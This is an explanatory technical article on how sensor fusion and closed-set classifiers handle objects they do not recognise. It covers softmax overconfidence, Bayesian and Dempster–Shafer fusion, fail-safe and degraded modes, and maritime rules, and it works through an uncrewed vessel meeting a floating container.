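# How automated sensor fusion behaves when it meets objects it does not recognise, and how to make it fail safely

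## How sensors and classifiers are combined, and what makes an object unrecognised

Sensor fusion means combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate of what is around a machine. Automated cars, ships, underwater vehicles and air-defence systems all use it, because every type of sensor misses things that another type picks up. Most of these systems also include a classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, which assigns each detected object to a class such as car, pedestrian, buoy or aircraft. The class affects how the machine expects the object to move, how much room it leaves, and whether it brakes or sounds an alarm.

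An unrecognised object is a real object that matches no class on the classifier's list, or that the classifier cannot reliably assign to one. Examples can include a kangaroo or a lorry lying on its side. Such an object may cause the system to report a hazard that does not exist (a false alarm) or miss a real one (a miss). It may also cause contradictory alerts, where two subsystems call for incompatible actions at the same time even though no component has broken.

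### What each sensor measures, and what it measures badly

A camera records how much light reaches each pixel, which gives classifiers the fine detail and texture they depend on. A single camera does not measure distance or speed, so software has to infer both from cues such as apparent size. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review that traces each sensor's errors to its physics, warns that on unfamiliar scenes this inference can be confident but geometrically wrong, with nothing in the output to show the error. Glare, darkness and fog also degrade the image. LED traffic lights and brake lights switch on and off rapidly, so a short exposure can record them as off.

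Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. A pulse that returns after τ seconds has hit a surface at range R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 400 nanoseconds means a surface 60 metres away. These measurements form a cloud of points with precise geometry. Ordinary pulsed lidar does not measure speed directly, but a newer, more expensive type that sweeps the laser's frequency does. Rain and fog absorb and scatter the beam. According to the same survey, the chance of detecting a distant object falls well below 50% in heavy rain and dense fog, and droplets near the sensor produce false points.

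Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's range and, from the shift in frequency, how fast it is approaching or receding. It works in the dark and copes with bad weather better than optical sensors do, but it is weak at measuring direction. Continental's ARS548, a recent car radar, has a horizontal resolution of about 1°, which at 300 metres is a little over 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. Reflections off metal surfaces can also create ghost targets. *NavEYE* (2026), which describes a fusion system for uncrewed surface vessels, reports that radar is good at detecting objects that do not broadcast their position. It also notes that weather and echoes from waves (sea clutter) interfere with radar, and that its accuracy falls with distance.

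Sonar works like radar but uses sound instead of radio waves. Underwater vehicles depend on it because seawater absorbs light and radio over short distances. Sonar is slow: sound travels at roughly 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so a pulse takes about a second to reach an object 750 metres away and return. The seabed and the surface also produce echoes.

The ultrasonic sensors in car bumpers work like sonar. Bosch, which makes such sensors, gives their range as up to four metres. Polestar's *Parking sensor detection and limitations*, a page of a car manual, restricts them to low speeds and warns that they can miss objects hanging from above. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Parking assistance* warns that a chain or a thin glossy pole can enter the sensors' "signal shadow" as the car gets close. The pulsing warning tone then stops instead of becoming continuous, so the driver hears the same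 silence as when nothing is there.

### One object, from detection to action

Suppose a kangaroo hops towards a road as an automated car approaches. The car's radar and lidar each produce detections, which indicate that something is present at a particular place. Tracking software then checks whether each detection belongs to an object it is already following. It predicts each tracked object's current position, accepts a detection that falls close enough to the prediction, and combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain (the Kalman filter is the standard method). A detection that matches no tracked object starts a new track. After a few cycles, the kangaroo has a track with a position, a velocity and a history.

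Next the classifier assigns a class. The prediction stage uses the track, and often the class, to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds. The class is useful because cars tend to keep to lanes and pedestrians can turn on the spot, but an animal that moves in bounds fits neither pattern. Finally, the planner compares the predicted path with the car's own and brakes, steers or carries on.

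Errors pass down this chain, and signs of them tend to be lost along the way. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* gives an example in which a camera is misaligned with the lidar by 1°, which displaces objects by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. The fusion software matches a pedestrian detected by the camera to the wrong cluster of lidar points. The tracker receives a measurement that looks consistent and reports a small position error. The predictor then produces a falsely narrow range of paths, and the planner accepts an unsafe gap in traffic. An object class that is new to the system can start the same sequence of errors.

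The chain also combines three questions that a safe system should keep separate: whether something is there, where it is going, and what it is. A car can avoid a kangaroo by answering only the first two. But many neural detectors find and classify objects in a single step and output a box only if some class scores above a threshold. An object that resembles none of the known classes may therefore produce no box, even if it is solid. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that the software may misclassify an object absent from its training data or ignore it entirely.

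The hardware does not require this. ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, has a published message format for objects tracked by the ARS548 radar, called *ContinentalArs548Object*. It has one field for existence probability, the estimated probability that the track corresponds to a real object. Position, velocity and acceleration have their own fields, each with an error estimate. Eight more fields hold class scores, including "animal", "hazard" and "unknown". An object can therefore have an existence probability of 98, a well-measured velocity and a high score for "unknown", and a planner can decide to brake using only the first two. Whether an object counts as recognised also depends on the list of classes, so the same kangaroo may count as recognised by this radar, which has a broad "animal" class, and as unrecognised by a camera network with no animals in its training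 set.

### Where the data come together

Engineers can merge sensor data at different stages of processing, and the stage they choose determines whether anyone can later tell that two sensors disagreed. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Logical interface between sensors and data fusion unit* (2026) allows sensors to send detections, features and finished objects to the fusion software, and includes free space among the objects a sensor may report.

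Fusing raw or lightly processed data keeps the most information. *RadarXFormer* (2026), a paper on combining radar with camera images, points out that this kind of fusion also needs very exact alignment. Timing matters as well as angle, because at 30 metres a second, a 10-millisecond offset between two clocks displaces an object by 0.3 metres. The network turns its inputs into one answer, so a conflict between them, such as lidar points over a patch of image that looks like empty road, is lost unless the designers check for it before fusion. Even then, they have to work out whether the conflict is real or the sensors are just badly aligned.

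In feature-level fusion, separate networks turn each sensor's data into learned features, which are numerical summaries of shape, texture or motion, and another network merges them. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion for vehicles, calls this the most widely used approach. Some of these networks learn to shift weight from one sensor to another. TransFusion, for example, gives the lidar more weight when the image gets worse. This makes the output more robust, but the planner still receives a single list of objects, and the disagreement between the sensors shows only in the weights the network gave them. Another design, the Mixture of Multi-Modal Experts, makes the disagreement easier to see. It runs camera-only, lidar-only and combined decoders in parallel and routes each candidate object to the decoder best suited to the current state of the sensors, so the routing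 can be used as a signal that a sensor has degraded.

Object-level fusion merges finished lists of objects, one from each sensor. This makes disagreements easy to see, such as when the radar's list has an object at 80 metres and the camera's list does not. Designers still have to write a rule to settle them, and that rule has limited information because the camera's list may have no entry either when the road is empty or when an object scored below the threshold for every class. *RadarXFormer* also criticises this kind of fusion for depending heavily on the accuracy of each detector. Contradictory alerts arise most easily in object-level fusion too. If emergency braking acts on the radar's list while the planner acts on the merged one, they can respond to the same object in opposite ways.

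Adding sensors or models does not settle such conflicts by itself. As Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) observe in *Connected Dependability Cage*, the system must still decide which version matches the surroundings. Their monitoring architecture for automated vehicles runs several different perception models side by side, compares their object lists and excludes any model that deviates too far from the others. This should work when only one model is wrong, but if all of them learned from data without kangaroos, they may well agree on a wrong answer.

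### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input differs markedly from the data on which a model was trained, so the model's measured accuracy no longer applies. Li and colleagues divide such inputs into three kinds. The first is an unseen class, such as the kangaroo in their example. The second is a known object in an unusual form, such as a car with a large bullbar or a trailer. The third is an ordinary object that looks different to the sensor because of lighting or weather. Inputs from a dirty lens or a lidar in fog also belong to the third kind.

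Statisticians express part of this distinction with probability distributions, where X is the sensor data and Y is the labels. Semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, P(Y), typically by adding new categories. Covariate shift changes only P(X), so the categories stay the same while the data look different.

Impaired sensors and unfamiliar objects need different remedies. When fog obscures the camera's view, a radar may be unaffected, so a second type of sensor helps a great deal. Cars can also monitor the sensors themselves. ISO's *Road vehicles — Data communication between sensors and data fusion unit* (2021), an earlier edition of the interface standard, already listed a signal for sensor blockage. But according to Polestar's manual, the car cannot always identify an obstructed parking sensor. With a new kind of object, every sensor may be working perfectly, and a second camera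 only supplies another clear picture of something the classifier has no category for.

In practice, the line between familiar and unfamiliar objects is unclear. An overturned lorry may count as an odd lorry or a new kind of obstacle, depending on how the designers defined the classes. Li and colleagues add that real three-dimensional scans are sparse and incomplete, which makes the line even harder to draw.

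### Why a classifier can be confident about something it has never seen

It would be convenient if the classifier's confidence simply dropped whenever an input was unfamiliar. Often it does not, and the arithmetic explains why. A closed-set classifier must choose from its list and cannot answer "none of these". It computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

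pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Each class gets its share of the total, so the probabilities always add up to one. Take a classifier that has only three classes, with invented scores:

| Input | Raw scores (pedestrian, cyclist, car) | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|
| A person on a crossing | 9, 6, 4 | 94.6%, 4.7%, 0.6% |
| A kangaroo | 1, −2, −4 | 94.6%, 4.7%, 0.6% |
| A kangaroo, all scores doubled | 2, −4, −8 | 99.7%, 0.2%, under 0.1% |

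The person fits "pedestrian" well, while the kangaroo fits no class well but fits "pedestrian" best. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, which are identical in the first two rows, so it produces identical percentages, and nobody can tell the person from the kangaroo by those percentages alone.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high confidence far from their training data. They are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a simple linear function in each. An input moved far enough from the training data in one direction stays inside a single region, where the gaps between the scores generally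 keep growing with distance. Softmax turns these growing gaps into confidence that approaches 100%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far away and its confidence cannot climb arbitrarily high. This limit may not prevent high confidence, though, since a gap of three was enough for 94.6% in the table.

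Unknown objects can cause trouble even when they closely resemble a known class. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested classifiers that knew 50 types of aircraft on photographs of 50 other types. Among the unfamiliar aircraft that a classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, they counted how many got past the usual safeguard, which rejects any image whose top softmax score is too low. An older image network let 48% through, while a newer and more capable one let through 87%. The newer network also identified and accepted 50% of the aircraft it did know, against 10% for the older one, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured it. These were deliberately hard lookalikes in still photographs, so the percentages should not be applied to roads or shipping lanes, but they do show that a better classifier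 is not necessarily better at rejecting unknown objects.

What the closed-set classifier leaves out can be written down exactly. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on open-set recognition (classification that allows for unknown classes), writes its output as p(y | x, y ∈ C): the probability of class y given the image x and given that the true class is in the known set C. An open-set system adds a separate score S(x) and answers "unknown" when S(x) falls below a threshold, and researchers have proposed many ways of computing that score. There is a condition further upstream as well. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::DetectedMovingObject::CandidateMovingObject Struct Reference*, documentation for a data format used in driving simulation, requires the probabilities of an object's candidate classes to sum to one and defines them as conditional on the object existing. Put together, this gives

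P(a real pedestrian) = P(something is there) × P(it is on the list) × P(pedestrian, if on the list)

A closed-set system in effect sets the middle factor, the probability that the object is on its list of classes, to 1. For the kangaroo, with an existence probability of 0.98 and a softmax output of 0.946, it calculates a 93% chance of a real pedestrian. If the true probability that such an object is on the list were 10%, the result would be about 9%. The chance that something solid is there would still be 98%.

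### Stopping, carrying on and degrading

A system can respond in several ways when there is reason to doubt its picture of its surroundings, but engineers name these responses inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the competing usages and proposes definitions based on a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-safe system gives up its function after a fault and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps delivering its function at full normal performance, which in practice requires backups. A fail-degraded system still delivers its function safely, but with less performance.

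Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. One motor fails and releases the steering rack, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only some of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* instead uses "fail-operational" for reduced but safe operation, which Stolte and colleagues would call fail-degraded.

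In graceful degradation, a system gives up speed, scope or functions in planned steps as its information worsens, and stays safe at each step. The term is used more narrowly in computing, where *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes it as shutting down less important applications so that more important ones keep running. For a vehicle, the steps usually concern its operational design domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to operate. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a proposal by Colwell and colleagues under which a car that loses some detection range continues to operate within a smaller part of that domain.

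By a rough calculation, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 100 metres from about 105 km/h. If fog cuts its detection range from 100 metres to 50, it can still stop within that range from 72 km/h, so it can keep driving if it slows down by about a third.

Stopping is the simplest response to program, but it is sometimes a bad one. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* notes that a car might safely halt at once in a highway lane reserved for such vehicles, whereas doing the same on a crowded city street could be disastrous. A ship that cuts its engines still drifts, and an air-defence battery that shuts down leaves what it was protecting exposed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), which reviews work on what automated vehicles do after a fault, likewise concludes that a split between working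 and not working is too crude, because when and how a vehicle stops affects how safe the outcome is.

This vocabulary was developed to describe faults, and an unrecognised object is not a fault. Stolte and colleagues state that their definitions presume an adequate specification and a full account of the technology's limits. When the kangaroo appears, every component may be working exactly as its makers intended, so a system that degrades only when a part reports a failure will continue at full speed. In the architecture of Aslam and colleagues, the trigger is instead a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks during operation whether the perception models' output can be trusted. If it finds an object unlike the training data, the car switches from its neural networks to simpler software that groups lidar points into clusters and fits basic shapes to them, with an emergency stop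 as a further fallback. The switch depends on the monitor detecting that the object is unfamiliar, which softmax confidence often fails to reveal.

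## A worked example: a vessel's sonar, radar and classifier disagree about a floating container

This case and its numbers are invented, except for numbers credited to a source. An uncrewed survey vessel crosses open water at 10 metres a second (about 19 knots) in waves a metre high. A shipping container lost from a cargo ship floats 300 metres ahead. It is 12 metres long, with about 30 centimetres of its height showing between waves.

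The vessel's sonar receives a strong echo from the container ahead, because a steel box of that size reflects sound well. The radar receives a weak echo that comes and goes as waves wash over the container. The camera feeds a closed-set classifier with four classes: ship, small boat, buoy and wave. The classifier's training images included no containers, and the container's dark, foam-lined edge looks more like a wave than a boat, so it outputs "wave" with 97% confidence.

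The vessel takes two seconds to respond to a command and then slows by half a metre per second every second, so it needs 120 metres to stop. That leaves 180 metres, or 18 seconds, to decide.

### How working parts produce contradictory alerts

The sonar feeds an obstacle-avoidance program. When three pulses in a row return an echo above a set strength, the program raises an alert that there is an obstacle ahead and the vessel should stop or turn. Each pulse takes 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres and back, so the alert comes after little more than a second. A separate navigation program works from a list of objects that the radar and camera have found. The list is empty, so this program reports that the path is clear and the vessel should hold its course and speed. An operator on shore sees both messages.

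The radar doesn't report the container because of its thresholds. Waves also reflect radar, so the detection threshold has to be above their echoes to keep them from filling the screen. Suppose the container's echo exceeds that threshold on one sweep in five, when a crest lifts the container. To prevent false alarms, the tracker confirms an object only if it appears on at least three sweeps out of five. A ship is easily confirmed because it appears on nearly every sweep, but the container has about a 6% chance of being confirmed in any given five sweeps.

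The alerts can also contradict each other over time, because the sonar covers only 30° on either side of the bow. If the obstacle-avoidance program turns the vessel by 35°, the container leaves the sonar's view, and after a few pulses without an echo the program deletes the track and cancels the alert. The navigation program then steers back towards the original route, and the sonar detects the container again, now closer. A better tracker would record each sensor's field of view and treat a missing echo as evidence that an object has gone only if the object was within that field.

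Sensors on real boats have mismatches like these. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) describes recordings from trials of an Odin-class uncrewed boat with a radar and a lidar. The radar updates 0.8 times a second and covers 50 to 1,612 metres, with a 65° blind sector behind the boat. The lidar updates 10 times a second but is reliable only out to 50 metres, with weaker coverage to 80. A boat travelling at 10 metres a second would move 12.5 metres between radar updates and one metre between lidar scans. In one recording, another vessel came within about 30 metres and left again, so the tracker had to switch from radar to lidar and back. In another, targets kept disappearing into the radar's blind sector.

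Researchers have tested other sensor combinations. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes a tracker that Helgesen and colleagues tested in 2022 with radar, lidar, ordinary cameras and infrared cameras. It divides ambiguous detections among nearby tracks and keeps updating the probability that each tracked object exists. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) reports a test at a marina in Cyprus, where a lidar and a camera mounted on shore followed an inflatable boat. The lidar was more accurate at close range, but the camera kept following the boat after the lidar had lost it. The tracker could also choose, at each step, the sensor expected to reduce its uncertainty most, which gave a good balance between accuracy and continuity.

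That last idea could backfire with the container, because a classifier that is confidently wrong also reduces uncertainty. None of these trials shows whether it would, since they measured how well software follows boats and other known objects. All their sensors also worked above the water, where the container barely shows.

The last source of contradiction is the class list. The sonar program has no list and responds to anything that reflects enough sound (sonar classifiers do have lists, and have their own trouble with unfamiliar objects). The camera classifier has four labels, one of which, "wave", the planner takes to mean that there is nothing to avoid. The two outputs describe different things, and they contradict each other when the planner treats "wave" as "nothing solid here".

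### Combining the three reports with Bayes' rule

A planner needs one number to act on, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to get it. Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if there is an obstacle, divided by the probability of getting it if there is none. A ratio above 1 is evidence for an obstacle and a ratio below 1 is evidence against. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply:

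odds after the reports = odds before × L(sonar) × L(radar) × L(classifier)

Suppose that in trials the sonar returned a strong echo from 50% of obstacles and from 1% of stretches of open water, which gives a ratio of 50. The radar showed little for 45% of obstacles and 90% of open water, which gives 0.5. The classifier output "wave" for 2.85% of obstacles and 95% of open water, which gives 0.03. Before any report comes in, the designers put the chance of an obstacle on this stretch of the route at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

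| Reports included | Product of ratios | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| Sonar | 50 | 33.6% |
| Sonar and radar | 25 | 20.2% |
| Sonar, radar and classifier | 0.75 | 0.75% |

With all three reports, the vessel ends up slightly less worried about an obstacle than it was before the sonar echo.

Whether 0.75% is low enough to ignore depends on the costs. Let S be the cost of slowing down, C the cost of a collision and p the probability of an obstacle. If slowing reliably prevents the collision, it is worth doing when

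p × C > S, or p > S / C

Say slowing costs $500 in lost survey time and a collision costs $50,000. Slowing is then worthwhile only if the probability of a collision is above 1%. At 0.75%, carrying on has an expected cost of $375, less than the $500 for slowing, so the vessel holds its speed and hits the container.

The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio of 0.03 is wrong. It came from trials with ships, small boats and buoys, all of which the classifier had learned to recognise, so it describes how often the classifier mistakes those objects for waves. If the classifier outputs "wave" as often for a low-lying container as for open water, the output is no evidence either way, and its ratio is 1. The probability of an obstacle is then 20.2%, and the expected cost of carrying on rises to about $10,000, so the vessel should slow down.

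Of course, the vessel cannot know in advance that the object is a container. But the designers can allow for the possibility. Let u be the share of obstacles in these waters that belong to no class on the list, and suppose that all of those look like waves to the classifier as often as open water does. The classifier's ratio becomes

L = 0.03 × (1 − u) + 1 × u

If one obstacle in ten is of an unlisted kind, the ratio is 0.127 and the probability of an obstacle is about 3%, three times the threshold. The decision changes once u exceeds roughly 1%, so the original calculation was safe only if at least 99 out of 100 obstacles were of kinds on the classifier's list. A designer would need good evidence about floating debris to believe that.

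The result is also sensitive to the cost estimates. If a collision costs $100,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold halves to 0.5% and the vessel should slow down even at 0.75%. The object might be a swamped boat with people holding on to it, in which case both dollar figures are far too low.

### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once it is settled whether an obstacle is there, one sensor's mistake makes another's no more likely. For the radar and the camera this is doubtful. Both work above the surface, so an object that floats low is hard for both of them to pick up. Suppose half the obstacles in the trials floated high and half floated low, with these results:

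| | Radar shows little | Classifier outputs "wave" |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 90% | 95% |
| Obstacle floating high | 10% | 0% |
| Obstacle floating low | 80% | 5.7% |

Averaged over the two kinds of obstacle, the radar still misses 45% and the classifier 2.85%. But every obstacle the classifier misses now floats low, and the radar misses most of those too. Both sensors miss 4.56% of the low obstacles (80% of 5.7%) and none of the high ones, which makes 2.28% overall. In open water, both report nothing 85.5% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.027, whereas multiplying the sensors' separate ratios gave 0.015. With the sonar included, the probability of an obstacle is 1.3%, so the vessel should slow down after all, even though this calculation still uses the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects.

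Update rates can do more damage. A camera that delivers ten frames a second can produce ten "wave" outputs during a single radar sweep. If the software treats just two frames as independent reports, it multiplies by 0.03 twice and the probability of an obstacle falls to about 0.02%. The second frame adds no new information, because it gives the same classifier another image of the same container. The same error can also cause false alarms. A cloud of bubbles may return a strong sonar echo on every pulse, and software that counts each pulse separately will soon assign a near-certain probability to an obstacle that does not exist.

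The calculation also assumes that all three reports are about the same patch of water. If the camera is slightly misaligned, the classifier may be correctly labelling a wave next to the container.

### Dempster–Shafer combination and Zadeh's example

Bayesian fusion gives the planner a single probability, which does not show whether the sensors had little evidence or strongly disagreed. Dempster–Shafer theory is meant to keep that information. Each source distributes a total belief of 1 over the possible answers, and it may assign some of that belief to a group of answers without dividing it among them. A camera in thick fog can assign all its belief to "obstacle or clear water", which means it provides no evidence for either one.

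According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), Arthur Dempster proposed the rule for combining two sources and Glenn Shafer then built it into the theory. The rule multiplies every belief from one source by every belief from the other and gives each product to whatever the two answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1:

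m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over every pair B and C whose overlap is A

Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, devised the best-known objection to this rule. In the version printed in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy*, two doctors examine a patient. One has a belief of 0.99 in meningitis and 0.01 in a brain tumour. The other has 0.99 in concussion and 0.01 in a tumour. The products are:

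| | Concussion, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
| Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 (tumour) |

The conflict adds up to 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the combined belief in a tumour is 1, or certainty, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

The same thing could happen on the vessel. If the sonar classifier assigns 0.99 to "rock" and 0.01 to "whale", and the camera assigns 0.99 to "wave" and 0.01 to "whale", the combined output is "whale" with complete certainty. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is the same however small the two "whale" values are, as long as both are positive.

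Defenders of Dempster's rule can point out that each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a belief of exactly zero. If both doctors are fully reliable, meningitis and concussion are impossible, and only a tumour remains. Bayes' rule would give the same answer from the same zeros. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory of that name, discusses a defence by Rolf Haenni, who considered the example misleading. It objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original open. The objection is fair, but changing the inputs may well be the right response. If each doctor moves 0.01 of belief from the favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, Dempster's rule gives 49.7% to meningitis, 49.7% to concussion and 0.5% to a tumour, which is close to what most people would expect. No sensor should therefore assign zero belief to something that is physically possible.

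Discounting does this systematically. If a source is only 90% reliable, the designer multiplies all its beliefs by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on "any of these". Other remedies change what happens to the conflict. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* and *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compare several of them on a milder version of the example, with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1. Applied to Zadeh's original numbers, the main ones give:

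| Method | Belief in a tumour | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 100% | Nothing left |
| Dempster, each doctor discounted by 10% | 1.0% | 46.9% each to meningitis and concussion, 5.3% to "any of the three" |
| Yager | 0.01% | 99.99% to "any of the three" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.01% | 98.01% to "meningitis or concussion", 0.99% each to "meningitis or tumour" and "concussion or tumour" |
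| Smets | 0.01% | 99.99% to "none of the three" |

Yager's rule treats disagreement as ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps more detail because it records which answers were in dispute. Smets's rule does not assume that the true answer is on the list, so it alone reserves belief for something unknown. It suits the container well, but high conflict does not prove that an object is new. A faulty sensor, or two sensors pointing at different patches of water, would produce the same level of conflict.

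Some designers keep Dempster's rule but reject its answer when the conflict is too high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that any such limit is arbitrary, because software with a limit of 0.70 would accept an answer with a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one with 0.7001. Most engineering thresholds have a similarly sharp cutoff, including the 1% used for slowing down, but the 1% follows from costs that someone can check.

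The choice of rule matters a great deal for the container. Leave the radar out, and say the sonar has a belief of 0.8 in an obstacle and the camera 0.95 in clear water, with the remainder of each uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives 17% to an obstacle, 79% to clear water and 4% to "either". Yager's gives 4%, 19% and 77%. A planner that slows down whenever most of the belief is uncommitted would slow under Yager's rule and carry on under Dempster's. (These figures leave out the 1% prior, so they cannot be compared with the earlier threshold.)

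If the designers discount the camera completely, both rules give 80% for an obstacle and 20% for "either". Setting the classifier's likelihood ratio to 1 likewise removed its influence from the Bayesian calculation. Both theories give sensible results for an unrecognised object once the classifier's output has been discounted, but neither provides a way to tell from a single confident "wave" that it should be.

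### Doubt under the collision regulations

Sailors have dealt with ambiguous radar echoes for decades, and the law gives them a simpler procedure. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* prints the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) alongside the American inland rules. Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight, hearing and all other available means. Sonar seems to be one of those means, so a planner that ignores it because the camera shows a wave is hard to reconcile with the rule.

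Rule 6 requires a safe speed. In choosing it, a vessel with radar must consider, among other things, that radar may not detect small vessels, ice and other floating objects at an adequate range. Rule 7 covers the risk of collision: "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." It also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information. Under Rule 8, a vessel that needs more time to assess the situation must slow down or stop.

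Rules 7 and 8 apply here because the survey vessel's systems have not established that the object is a container, and the sonar echo could come from a capsized boat. If the object were known to be a container, it would be debatable how far the rules applied, since much of their text concerns encounters between vessels. Rule 2 also holds owners and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires.

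Taken literally, "any doubt" would mean a probability threshold close to zero, and a vessel that reacted to every whitecap would make little progress, so some judgement about what counts as a doubt is unavoidable. The rules still treat the evidence very differently from the first Bayesian calculation, in which the weak radar return and the "wave" label cancel out the sonar echo. Under the rules, a strong echo that the other sensors cannot explain is enough to create doubt, and a weak radar return is too scanty to remove it.

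The response in Rule 8 is also less disruptive than an emergency stop. If the vessel halves its speed as soon as the sonar alert arrives, it will need only 35 metres to stop and will have about 46 seconds to decide instead of 18. In that time the sonar can send many more pulses, the radar can make more than 30 sweeps, and the operator can look at the camera picture. The extra sweeps give the radar more chances to detect the container when a crest lifts it into view, but they are useful only if the software does not treat them all as independent.

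### What the IMO code requires

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). It applies to cargo ships and excludes warships. Governments are also invited to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage, which would probably include a small survey vessel. IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

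Autonomous ships must comply with the COLREGs, including the duty to keep a look-out. Under the code, the navigation system should also continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. The code sets goals and leaves the methods to designers and national authorities, so it gives no detection ranges or probability thresholds. A human master, on board or ashore, remains responsible for the ship.

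Under the code, the navigation system should coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands, which would rule out one program turning the vessel away while another steers it back. There should also, if practicable, be no more than one alert for one situation. That would spare the operator two opposite messages, but a designer could also comply by merging them into a single "path clear" message. The code also requires an alert to tell the operator enough to understand the consequences and choose an action, which suggests one message that includes the disagreement, such as "strong sonar echo at 300 metres, not confirmed by radar or camera".

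The code also defines degraded, fallback and unsafe states. Each system has an operational design domain, and the ship has an operational envelope, which describes what it can safely do. If one system leaves its domain while the ship stays within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state planned in advance. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state. For the survey vessel, slowing down and relying on the sonar would be a degraded state, and holding position until an operator takes over could be a fallback state.

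These stages begin only when the ship detects that something is wrong. Under the code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design domain, and the code's examples of limits include geographical boundaries, wind speed and wave height. A container breaches none of these, so the software will treat the encounter as normal operation unless the designers write "objects ahead belong to a known class" into the classifier's domain and add a runtime monitor that can test whether this condition holds.

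Fallback states carry risks too. The code says they should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment, and should not create an intolerable risk. But a stopped vessel can become an obstacle to others. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an uncrewed boat stalled, and a second one ran into its side while officials were trying to fix a software fault. David Jeans of Reuters reported that the second boat vaulted over the first one's deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

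Weeks earlier, in a separate test, an uncrewed boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop, a defence news site, that a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine. The Reuters report, carried by the newspaper Dawn, cites one anonymous source who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment. The sensor data are not public, so it is impossible to say whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it and did not act.

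## Mine-hunting sonar and objects missing from the training set

In the floating-container example, the obstacle-avoidance program had no list of classes and reacted to any strong echo. A mine-hunting vehicle cannot work that way, because rocks, wreckage and dumped rubbish return echoes too, so it needs a classifier to pick out possible mines. That classifier is usually trained on a handful of shapes, and a mine of an unfamiliar design may match none of them.

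### From a strip of seabed to an identified object

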